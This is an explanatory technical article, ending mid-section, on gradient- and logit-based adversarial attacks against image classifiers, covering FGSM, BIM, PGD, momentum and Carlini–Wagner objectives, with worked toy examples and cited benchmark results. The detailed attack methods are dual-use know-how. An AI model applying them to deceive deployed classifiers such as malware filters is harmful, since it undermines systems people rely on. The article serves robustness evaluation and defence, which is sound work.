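# Loss-gradient and logit-based adversarial attacks, from FGSM and PGD to Carlini–Wagner and SPSA

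## Classifiers, losses and the parts of an attack

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning classifier is a search for a small change to an input that makes the classifier mislabel the input. In the familiar case, someone adds a faint pattern of noise to a photograph that a neural network labels correctly. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the network now puts it in a different class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing this in image classification, and say it could do harm in self-driving cars and malware filters.

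Researchers also use attacks to test defences, running them against the defended model and reporting how often it still gives the right label. An attack can fail because the model has no adversarial examples within the allowed distance of the input, or because the attack cannot find the many that exist. Some of the standard attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD) follow the gradient of the loss used to train the model, while others (Carlini–Wagner, SPSA) work on the model's raw scores. On some models the two groups give very different results because of what each attack computes.

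### From input to loss

Take a classifier with K classes. For an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1) it computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_K, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The softmax gives the largest logit the largest probability, so it doesn't affect the label. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Those differences can be recovered from the probabilities using z_i − z_j = log p_i − log p_j, provided the computer stores the probabilities precisely enough. Doubling every logit keeps the label but pushes the largest probability closer to 1. Two classifiers can therefore agree on the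 label of every possible input and still report very different probabilities. Croce and Hein (2020) use this fact in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* to explain how a common attack can overestimate robustness.

The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the true class. Written in logits it is

CE = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

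The cross-entropy loss is close to zero when the model gives the true class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and change the input x to raise it.

The attacker's actual goal is a wrong label, though, and the quantity that tracks the label is the logit margin:

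m = z_y − max over j≠y of z_j

The margin m is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, so the attacker wants to lower it. With two classes, the cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(−m)), so the loss and the margin determine each other. With more classes, the loss no longer determines the margin. Suppose a ten-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.2 and the other nine share the rest equally. The label is right and the cross-entropy is 1.61. If the true class instead gets 0.4 and a single rival gets 0.5, the label is wrong but the cross-entropy is lower, at 0.92. Raising the loss usually moves the attacker towards an error, but a higher loss does not by itself mean that the classifier has made one.

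The sign convention varies between papers. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, minimise m, whereas Croce and Hein maximise −m and call it the "CW loss", after Carlini and Wagner.

### What counts as success

An adversarial example is a valid input x′ (for example, one with every pixel between 0 and 1) that the classifier labels wrongly and whose distance from the original x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The attacker accepts any wrong label in an untargeted attack, but aims for a specific label chosen in advance in a targeted attack.

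Two norms are common for measuring distance. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Sizes measured in the two norms are not interchangeable. For example, a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives an L∞ size of 0.031 and an L2 size of about 1.74.

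In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a picture with an L∞ budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. They explain that if a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average size w, then changing every input by ε in the worst direction moves the score by ε·w·n. This change grows with n while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays the same, so a small perturbation can have a large effect on an image with many pixels.

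An attack budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier could label. They used budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The 8 is on the 0–255 pixel scale, and other papers write it as 8/255 or 0.031. Nobody claims that these norms match human vision well, and Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity.

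Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly under a given attack at a given budget. At a budget of zero it is ordinary accuracy. At any other budget, it depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks labelled 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. It got 56.1% against FGSM, which takes a single step along the loss gradient. PGD takes many smaller steps, and at the same budget it reduced accuracy to 50.0% with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so every robust accuracy is an upper bound on what the model would score against the best possible attack, and the lowest figure anyone has obtained is the most informative. Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the damage the best possible attack would do and the damage that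 attack does.

Current papers often report more than one figure for this reason. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark.

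### Two ways to look robust

A model can score well under attack because it has few adversarial examples, or because its gradients mislead the attacker, which is called gradient masking. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), where it covers defences that remove useful gradients but often leave the model vulnerable, such as replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines it more broadly, to include gradients that are too small, too noisy or in the wrong direction. Gradients can be too small because of softmax saturation, in which one probability is so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes. Gradient masking can occur whether or not the defender intended it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018)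 reserves a separate term, obfuscated gradients, for defences whose design guarantees masking.

The best-known method for removing adversarial examples, as opposed to hiding them, is adversarial training: attack the model during training and teach it the right labels for the attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean inputs and the loss on FGSM examples, and on MNIST a network's error rate against FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the general version as a problem with two layers:

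min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the perturbation, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model against the perturbations that attack finds. Training against a weak attack can leave the model vulnerable to stronger ones. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets learned to handle those examples specifically and showed no robustness against PGD.

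### Taking an attack apart

Attacks with different names have much in common. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) broke well-known attacks into interchangeable components and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them previously unexplored. A coarser split is enough to examine saturation: every attack discussed here has an objective, a source of direction and a search.

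The objective is the number that the attacker tries to push up or down: the cross-entropy or the logit margin.

The source of direction is how the attacker learns which way to change x. One option is backpropagation, as in training, but differentiating with respect to the input instead of the parameters. This needs white-box access, complete knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. Another option is finite differences, where the attacker moves the input slightly in one direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the model's scores at the two points. This needs only score access, the ability to submit inputs and see the output scores. It is slower, because each comparison takes two queries and tests one direction, while a single backward pass gives the slope for every pixel. However, Uesato and colleagues note that finite differences measure how the scores change over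 an actual distance, while a gradient describes only an infinitely small neighbourhood of the current point.

The search is how the attacker uses the direction. FGSM uses the whole budget in one step. PGD takes many steps and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, projects the input back to the nearest point inside it. Carlini and Wagner use a penalty method: they minimise the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times a function that is zero or negative once the attack has succeeded, and they search for a suitable c. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fixed-budget attacks, which do as much damage as possible within ε, from minimum-norm attacks, which minimise the perturbation needed to succeed. FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks. Carlini–Wagner is a minimum-norm attack, so calculating robust accuracy from its results requires counting how many of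 the perturbations it found fit within ε.

| Attack | Objective | Source of direction | Search | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Cross-entropy | Backpropagation | One step of size ε | White-box |
| PGD | Cross-entropy | Backpropagation | Many projected steps | White-box |
| PGD on the margin | Logit margin | Backpropagation | Many projected steps | White-box |
| Carlini–Wagner | Logit margin, towards a target class | Backpropagation | Penalty method | White-box |
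| SPSA, as Uesato and colleagues use it | Logit margin | Finite differences | Many projected steps | Scores only |

BIM, the basic iterative method, would share PGD's row, but unlike BIM, PGD starts from a random point near the original input. In the results of Mądry and colleagues, "CW" refers to PGD run on Carlini and Wagner's loss, so those figures belong in the third row, not the fourth. On their CIFAR-10 network, that attack left 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps, making it slightly weaker than ordinary PGD with 20 steps.

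The table also shows that "pure-logit" and "gradient-free" are different properties, though people often confuse them. An attack is pure-logit if its objective uses the raw scores without passing them through the softmax, and gradient-free if it finds its direction without backpropagating. Carlini–Wagner is pure-logit but depends entirely on gradients, while SPSA in the form above is both pure-logit and gradient-free. An attacker could also run SPSA on the cross-entropy, which would make it gradient-free but not pure-logit. It would then inherit the weakness of the cross-entropy, because where the loss is flat, finite differences are as uninformative as the gradient.

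The chain rule shows where saturation gets in. Sheatsley and colleagues use it to split the gradient of any loss into two factors, which in terms of logits are

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂z · ∂z/∂x

The factor on the right, the Jacobian, describes how the logits change with the input. It is a property of the network and is the same for every attack objective. The other factor describes how the objective changes with the logits. For the margin, its entries are always +1 for the true class, −1 for the strongest rival and 0 for all other classes. For the cross-entropy, its entries depend on the probabilities, so this is the factor that saturation affects.

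An evaluator can change one part of an attack while holding the others fixed. Croce and Hein did this on 43 models trained to resist L∞ perturbations. The version of PGD that most often did best reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84% with the cross-entropy as its objective and to 50.42% with the margin. Keeping the cross-entropy but switching to their improved search, which adjusts its own step size, reduced it only to 54.00%. On these models, changing the objective lowered average accuracy about five times as much as changing the search. The margin is not the better objective for every model, however, and the network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception.

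### A small example to carry along

Real networks have too many inputs to follow by hand, so it helps to have a toy classifier in which every quantity is visible. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which may take any value, and three classes:

- z1 = s(2 + 2x1 − x2)
- z2 = s(1 + x1 + x2)
- z3 = 0

The starting point is x = (0, 0) and the true class is 1. The positive number s multiplies every logit, which doesn't change which logit is largest, so s doesn't affect the decision at any input.

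At the starting point the logits are 2s, s and 0. With s = 1 the softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the cross-entropy is 0.408. The model is right without being especially sure of itself. The margin is 2s − s = s. Near the starting point class 2 remains the strongest rival, and the margin there is

m = s(1 + x1 − 2x2)

The attacker should therefore lower x1 and raise x2. Under an L∞ budget of ε, changing both by the full ε reduces the margin the most, to s(1 − 3ε), which reaches zero at ε = 1/3. In the L2 norm, the nearest point on the decision boundary is (−0.2, 0.4), at a distance of 1/√5 ≈ 0.447. Class 3 is further away in both norms.

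Neither distance depends on s, so adversarial examples exist for every L∞ budget above 1/3 and for none below it, whether s is 1 or 1,000. If an attack succeeds at one scale and fails at another with the same budget, the difference comes from the attack, since the classifier is equally robust at both scales.

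## Attacks that follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss

FGSM, BIM and PGD all backpropagate the cross-entropy loss and differ only in the number of steps, the step size and the starting point.

### One step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as if it were a straight line near the input. Write g for the gradient ∇_x L(x, y), which holds one slope for each pixel. For a small perturbation δ,

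L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

An L∞ budget lets the attacker choose each δ_i separately, anywhere between −ε and +ε. The sum is largest when δ_i is +ε wherever the slope is positive and −ε wherever it is negative, however steep or shallow the slope may be. So the best perturbation under this approximation is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y))

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε · Σ_i |g_i|. In practice the attacker also clips x′ to the valid range of pixel values, as the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. The whole attack costs one backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted it that cheap so that they could make fresh adversarial examples throughout training, which the earlier optimisation-based attack was too slow to do.

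Under an L2 budget, the same approximation gives a step of length ε along the gradient itself, x′ = x + ε · g/‖g‖₂. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) call this the fast gradient method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. A targeted attack replaces the true class with the desired class t and decreases the loss instead of increasing it. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) writes the one-step version as x′ = x − ε · sign(∇_x L(x, t)), and the same changes work for the iterative attacks.

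For logistic regression, FGSM finds exactly the perturbation of size ε that raises the loss most, because the score is a weighted sum of the inputs and the loss always rises as the true class's score falls. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the FGSM images at ε = 0.25. Deep networks are not linear, but FGSM with ε = 0.1 still made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of CIFAR-10 examples, assigning an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels.

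Goodfellow's group took results like these as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by examining how a network's output bends along the line from an image to its FGSM example. The image and the example lay in different linear regions, and the output was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This counts against the explanation, at least in its strict form. It matters less for the attack itself, because FGSM only needs the gradient at the original image to be a fair guide to where the loss is higher nearby.

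### What the gradient contains

The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit is p_y − 1, and with respect to any other logit it is p_i. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the input:

∇_x CE = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

Since 1 − p_y is the sum of the rivals' probabilities, this is the same as

∇_x CE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

Each bracket is the direction that most quickly closes the gap between one rival class and the true class, and is weighted by that rival's probability. If the bracketed vectors are about equally long, a rival with probability 0.2 has twenty times the influence of a rival with probability 0.01. When one rival has nearly all the probability not assigned to the true class, the gradient points in almost the same direction as an attack on the logit margin would take.

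The formula also shows that the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident, because the weights add up to 1 − p_y and so all shrink as p_y approaches 1. This doesn't change the FGSM perturbation, since multiplying a vector by a positive number leaves every sign unchanged, or that of the L2 version, which divides the gradient by its length. The fast gradient value method, a variant that uses the raw gradient instead of its sign, produces a perturbation that shrinks with the gradient. FGSM still has a problem when a badly saturated softmax makes the gradient values so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

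In the toy classifier at s = 1, the probabilities at the starting point are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The logit gradients are (2, −1) for class 1, (1, 1) for class 2 and (0, 0) for class 3, so

∇_x CE = (0.665 − 1)(2, −1) + 0.245(1, 1) ≈ (−0.42, 0.58)

FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves the input to (−ε, +ε). That is the best L∞ perturbation on this classifier, so the label flips as soon as ε exceeds 1/3.

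The L2 version is slightly worse than the best possible attack, needing a budget of 0.454 to reach a boundary 0.447 away. This is because it follows the gradient's exact direction, which includes a small contribution from class 3. The L∞ attack avoids this inefficiency because the step has the same signs for both rival classes, lowering x1 and raising x2.

### Many steps: BIM, PGD and momentum

The slope at the starting point becomes a poorer guide as the input moves away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, dealt with this by taking many small FGSM steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Their basic iterative method (BIM), which later papers often call I-FGSM, is

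x_0 = x,  x_{t+1} = Clip(x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)))

where α is the step size. The clipping resets any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, or out of the valid range, to the nearest permitted value. They set α to 1 on the 0–255 scale and ran for ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller. That is 20 steps at ε = 16, enough for a pixel to reach the edge of its allowed range with a few steps to spare.

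Kurakin's group also made a targeted version for ImageNet, a large photograph dataset with many dog breeds among its classes. An untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another, so the targeted version aims for the class the network rates least likely. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes the original BIM as this least-likely-class attack, although Kurakin's group presented the two as separate methods. The toolbox, a software library, implements BIM as PGD in the L∞ norm without a random start.

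A targeted attack on the toy classifier shows why recomputing the gradient helps. Suppose the attacker wants class 3 and has an L∞ budget of 1.2. At the starting point, following the gradient lowers x1 and raises x2. A single full step therefore leads to (−1.2, 1.2), where the logits are −1.6, 1 and 0, so the model predicts class 2 instead of class 3. With a step size of 0.1, the first few steps go in the same direction. Once class 2's logit exceeds class 1's, class 2 carries more weight in the gradient, and the attack starts to lower x2 again. After twelve steps, the input is at about (−1.2, −0.1), where both unwanted logits are −0.3 and the model predicts class 3, whose logit is 0. The logits in this model are linear in the input, so the change in gradient direction that makes the single step fail comes entirely from the loss.

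Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, adds a random start. *Torchattacks* (2020), another library of attacks, writes it out as

x_0 = x + u, with each entry of u drawn uniformly from −ε to ε
x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)))

Π is the projection back into the permitted region. In the L∞ norm it is the same as BIM's clipping, and in the L2 norm it shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. An attacker can also restart PGD from several random points and count the attack on an image as successful if any run succeeds.

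BIM doesn't need to clip to the budget if its step size α is ε/T, where T is the number of steps, because the input then can't move further than ε. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that PGD has no such guarantee, since its random start uses part of the budget and its step size is unrestricted. However, setting α to ε/T can leave some of the budget unused. If the gradient for a pixel has the opposite sign in one step out of ten, the pixel ends at 0.8ε instead of ε.

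Dong and colleagues added momentum, which carries past gradients forward into the current step:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇_x L(x_t, y) / ‖∇_x L(x_t, y)‖₁
x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

They call the attack MI-FGSM. With μ = 0 it reduces to BIM, and with μ = 1, their usual setting, it adds up all the gradients so far. They divide each gradient by the sum of its absolute values because gradients vary a lot in size from step to step, and the largest would otherwise dominate the total.

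The papers' usual settings differ in how far a pixel's value could change if every step moved it in the same direction. The last column below gives that distance as a multiple of the perturbation budget.

| Attack and data | Budget ε | Step α | Steps | Travel ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, ImageNet (Kurakin and colleagues) | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| MI-FGSM, ImageNet (Dong and colleagues) | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 1 |
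| PGD, MNIST (Mądry and colleagues) | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
| PGD, CIFAR-10, in training (same paper) | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| PGD, CIFAR-10, hardest test (same paper) | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 |

A pixel that starts at one edge of its range has to travel 2ε to reach the other, so only the last setting always lets it get there. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) reports that iterative attacks without restarts are highly sensitive to step size. Its attack draws the step size at random and got better results than standard PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without extra computation. Later attacks adjust the step size automatically.

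### How much iteration gained

Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on Inception v3, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Even at the smallest budget, 2 on the 0–255 scale, FGSM halved top-1 accuracy. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to a budget of 32 and approached zero only at 128, where the noise made the images unrecognisable to people as well. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an FGSM error rate of 63–69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32, which is consistent with that plateau. BIM did better than FGSM at every budget below 48, and its least-likely-class version caused the network to misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

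Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison on four ImageNet networks that had only ordinary training. They used 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly, with a budget of 16 and ten steps. The figures are success rates with full access to the target network.

| Network | FGSM | I-FGSM (BIM) | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 61.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
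| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| ResNet v2-152 | 72.9% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

Ten steps were enough to break almost every image that one step had missed, so momentum had no room to improve the success rate. Momentum did help with transfer, where the attacker builds an example on one network and tries it on another. FGSM examples built on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 28.2% of the time, compared with 22.8% for I-FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM, the version with momentum. Dong's team used MI-FGSM to win both attack contests at the NIPS 2017 conference. Momentum matters less to an evaluator with access to the defended model, although it can still help an attack get past a poor local maximum.

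The gap between single-step and multi-step attacks is widest on networks trained against FGSM. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. At the end of training it correctly labelled 75.43% of clean images, 94.22% of FGSM images and 1.49% of images from ten-step PGD. Its higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones shows that it had learned something about the attack. Mądry and colleagues, whose FGSM-trained networks failed in the same way, call this label leaking and attribute it to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces.

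Strengthening the attack lowers accuracy less on networks trained against PGD. The MNIST network from the same paper had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 95.6% under FGSM at a budget of 0.3. PGD lowered accuracy to 93.2% with 40 steps and 91.8% with 100. Running the 40-step attack from 20 random starts lowered it slightly further, to 90.4%, and using 100 steps with 20 starts lowered it to 89.3%.

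Mądry's group also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different points, often far apart, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The group conjectured from this that no attack using only the gradient of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD, which would make PGD a "universal" first-order attack. The MNIST restarts suggest some caution in inferring accuracy from similar losses, since 20 starts caused the model to misclassify images that it had still classified correctly after a single start.

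### A higher loss without an error

The conjecture is about how high the loss can go, but the attacker cares about the label, and the loss doesn't always determine whether the label is correct. If a classifier with K classes labels an input correctly, the true class has the largest probability, which must be at least 1/K, so the loss is at most log K. If the label is wrong, another class is at least as probable as the true class, so the true class has a probability of at most 1/2 and the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. A loss between log 2 and log K is therefore possible whether the label is right or wrong. With two classes, this range is the single value 0.69. With ten classes it runs from 0.69 to 2.30, and with a thousand from 0.69 to 6.91.

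In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) takes the contrast in the earlier ten-class example nearly to its extremes. With 1,000 classes of nearly equal probability, the true class might lead with 0.0015 against at most 0.001 for any other class, and the loss would be 6.50. If the true class had 0.4995 and one other class had 0.5005, the predicted label would be wrong, but the loss would be only 0.69.

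Neither output is close to saturated, so this is a separate objection to the cross-entropy. Robey argues that training and attacking require different things of a loss. A defender who pushes the loss below log 2 is guaranteed the correct label, but an attacker who raises it is guaranteed a misclassification only once it exceeds log K.

The example leaves open whether a real attacker would ever face such a choice, because it doesn't say that both outputs lie within reach of the same input. Robey and colleagues supply a case where two such outputs do, using a linear classifier with two inputs:

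- z1 = −x2
- z2 = −x1
- z3 = x1

The input is (0, −1), the true class is 1 and the L2 budget is 0.8. The logits are 1, 0 and 0, so the probabilities are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The gap with class 2 closes fastest along (−1, 1), and the gap with class 3 closes fastest along (1, 1). Because classes 2 and 3 are equally probable, the horizontal components of these two directions cancel in the cross-entropy gradient, which therefore points straight up.

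The perturbation (0, 0.8) gives the highest loss within the budget, 0.970, but the classifier still picks class 1, with logits of 0.2, 0 and 0. If the attacker targets class 3 and moves by (0.566, 0.566), the logits become 0.434, −0.566 and 0.566. The label is now wrong, even though the loss is lower, at 0.920. Maximizing the loss fails in the same way at every L2 budget between 0.707, where adversarial examples first appear, and 1. Improving the search beyond the first step would not help, because even a perfect search for the highest loss would end at a point the classifier still labels correctly.

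However, the failure depends on the norm. With an L∞ budget of 0.8, the loss on the same classifier is highest at the corners (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.8), and both perturbations are adversarial. BIM would still miss them, because it starts on the line where the sideways slope is zero and never leaves it. PGD's random start is almost always slightly to one side of that line. The rival class on that side then has slightly more weight, each step increases its lead, and the attack reaches the corner.

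### How often the mismatch matters

Robey and colleagues tested how common the problem is on trained networks, which constructed examples can't show. Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), searches for the largest logit gap in favour of each wrong class and keeps the best result. They compared it with PGD on CIFAR-10 networks trained in several ways, at a budget of 8/255. At the best checkpoint of the network trained with PGD, accuracy was 45.91% under 40-step PGD and 43.64% under ten-step BETA. On networks trained with TRADES and MART, two other forms of adversarial training, accuracy was about 3.5 percentage points lower under BETA than under PGD.

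That comparison varies more than the objective. With ten classes, BETA runs nine searches for each one PGD runs and computes 90 gradients to PGD's 40, and trying each class in turn could help regardless of the loss. BETA was also weaker than 40-step PGD on the final checkpoint of the PGD-trained network, where it left 40.21% accuracy against PGD's 39.45%.

With the search held fixed, neither loss was consistently stronger. The margin loss had an average advantage of 4.4 points on Croce and Hein's 43 models, but cross-entropy did better on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, where 40 steps reduced accuracy to 93.2%, compared with 94.0% for Carlini and Wagner's loss. On the ordinarily trained ImageNet networks, I-FGSM succeeded at least 98.6% of the time, so another objective could have raised the success rate by at most 1.4 points.

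The gradient formula suggests why the cross-entropy does so well in practice. Its direction goes seriously wrong only when several rival classes have similar probabilities and their gradients conflict. On many images only one or two other classes are plausible, so the weighted sum points in nearly the same direction as a margin attack. The choice of loss still matters when an evaluator compares two defences whose scores differ by three points, because a different objective could reverse their order. But a shift of a few points is far too small to explain a defence that keeps most of its accuracy under PGD and loses nearly all of it when the attacker switches to the margin.

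## Attacks on the margin between logits

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner introduced the best-known attack on the logit margin. Unlike PGD, it has no perturbation budget and searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier output a chosen label. Other researchers have since used its objective in PGD, so "CW" in a results table can mean either of two quite different procedures.

### Distance plus a penalty

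For an input x, a target class t and a measure of distance D, the attacker wants to

minimise D(x, x + δ), with x + δ a valid image that the classifier labels t

Gradient descent can't use the condition on the label, because the label jumps from one class to another and has no slope. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded, and solve

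minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

where the constant c > 0 sets how much a failure costs relative to distance. An earlier attack by Szegedy and colleagues, known as L-BFGS after its optimiser, had the same form but used the cross-entropy towards the target class. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls the loss the only difference between the two formulations. Carlini and Wagner's preferred version is

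f(x′) = max( max over i≠t of z_i − z_t, 0 )

This function reaches zero as soon as the target class has the largest logit. After that, the attacker can improve the total only by shrinking the perturbation. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the target's probability rises, so minimising it can push the input further past the decision boundary than necessary.

The toy classifier shows the effect of c when class 2 is the target and D is the squared L2 distance. Near the starting point f is s(1 + x1 − 2x2), and setting the gradient of the total to zero gives δ = (−cs/2, cs). If cs is below 0.4, this point falls short of the boundary and the attack fails. At cs = 0.4 it is (−0.2, 0.4), the nearest point on the boundary, and the minimum stays there for any larger c. The smallest c that works is therefore 0.4/s, so multiplying the logits by 1,000 divides the required c by 1,000 and leaves the perturbation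 unchanged.

On a real network, a large c makes the first steps of gradient descent reduce f with almost no regard for distance, so the attack can settle on a larger perturbation than it needs. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the search's solution was within 5% of the best they found at any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

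### Seven candidate objectives

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f. The table gives the untargeted forms from the first version of their paper, which depend on the true class y. Here p_r is the probability of the strongest rival, m is the logit margin, and softplus(a) = log(1 + exp(a)). The slopes are for the two-class case, where all seven functions depend on the input only through m, and they apply while the classifier is still correct.

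| Objective | Slope in m, two classes | First version: mean L2, success | Published version, random target: mean L2, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 = 1 + log p_y | 1 − p_y | 2.03, 100% | 4.35, 100% |
| f2 = max(p_y − p_r, 0) | 2p_y(1 − p_y) | 1.34, 78% | 3.22, 44% |
| f3 = softplus(p_y − p_r) − log 2 | about p_y(1 − p_y) | 1.33, 53% | 3.47, 44% |
| f4 = max(p_y − 0.5, 0) | p_y(1 − p_y) | 1.58, 73% | 4.03, 55% |
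| f5 = −log(2 − 2p_y) | p_y | 1.11, 100% | 3.58, 100% |
| f6 = max(m, 0) | 1 | 1.11, 100% | 3.47, 100% |
| f7 = softplus(m) − log 2 | p_y | 1.13, 100% | 3.53, 100% |

The means cover only successful attacks, so the low figure for f2 describes the easier 44% of cases. All the results shown use the change of variables described below. The distances are larger than those the same paper reports for the finished attack on MNIST, so they are more useful for ranking the objectives than as absolute sizes.

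With more than two classes, only f2, f3, f6 and f7 are non-positive exactly when the attack succeeds. If the true class has probability 0.4 and two other classes have 0.3 each, f4 is zero and f5 is negative even though the model still predicts the correct label. The cross-entropy objective f1 turns negative once p_y falls below 1/e, about 0.37, which doesn't guarantee an error either.

The slopes explain much of the ranking. When the classifier is confident, p_y is close to 1, so f5, f6 and f7 have a slope close to 1 and the other four have a slope close to 0. Although f5 uses probabilities, it still does well. With two classes it equals f7, because the logarithm of 1 − p_y undoes the exponential in the softmax. An objective can therefore use softmax probabilities and keep a useful slope, as long as the computer stores 1 − p_y accurately.

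Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results to the difficulty of finding one value of c that works throughout the attack. When the objective is flat near the original image, the attack needs a very large c to move the input at all, and for f4 the average was about a million. As the input moves, the gradient grows quickly. They measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is about half a million times larger, so a c large enough for the first step is far too large for later ones. The target's logit changes almost linearly along the line from the image to the adversarial example, so an objective based on it can use one value of c for the whole path.

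Carlini and Wagner call f1, the cross-entropy, the worst performer, even though it never failed and f2, f3 and f4 often did. Its weakness was that, with random targets, it needed perturbations about 25% larger than f6 did. The first version of the paper attributes this to f1 having no lower bound, so the attacker can keep reducing it by moving further from the original input after the label has changed. The published formulas also contain two apparent misprints. As printed, minimising f1 would make the target class less likely, and f5 takes the logarithm of a negative number.

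A later test supports the choice of logits. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) ran the full attack on two small CIFAR-10 networks. The attack succeeded on every image with the logit objective. With an objective computed after the softmax, its success rate fell to 88.62% on the network trained without explicit regularisation and 93.41% on the one trained with weight decay.

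### Keeping the image valid

Every pixel has to stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner replace each pixel with an unrestricted variable w:

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

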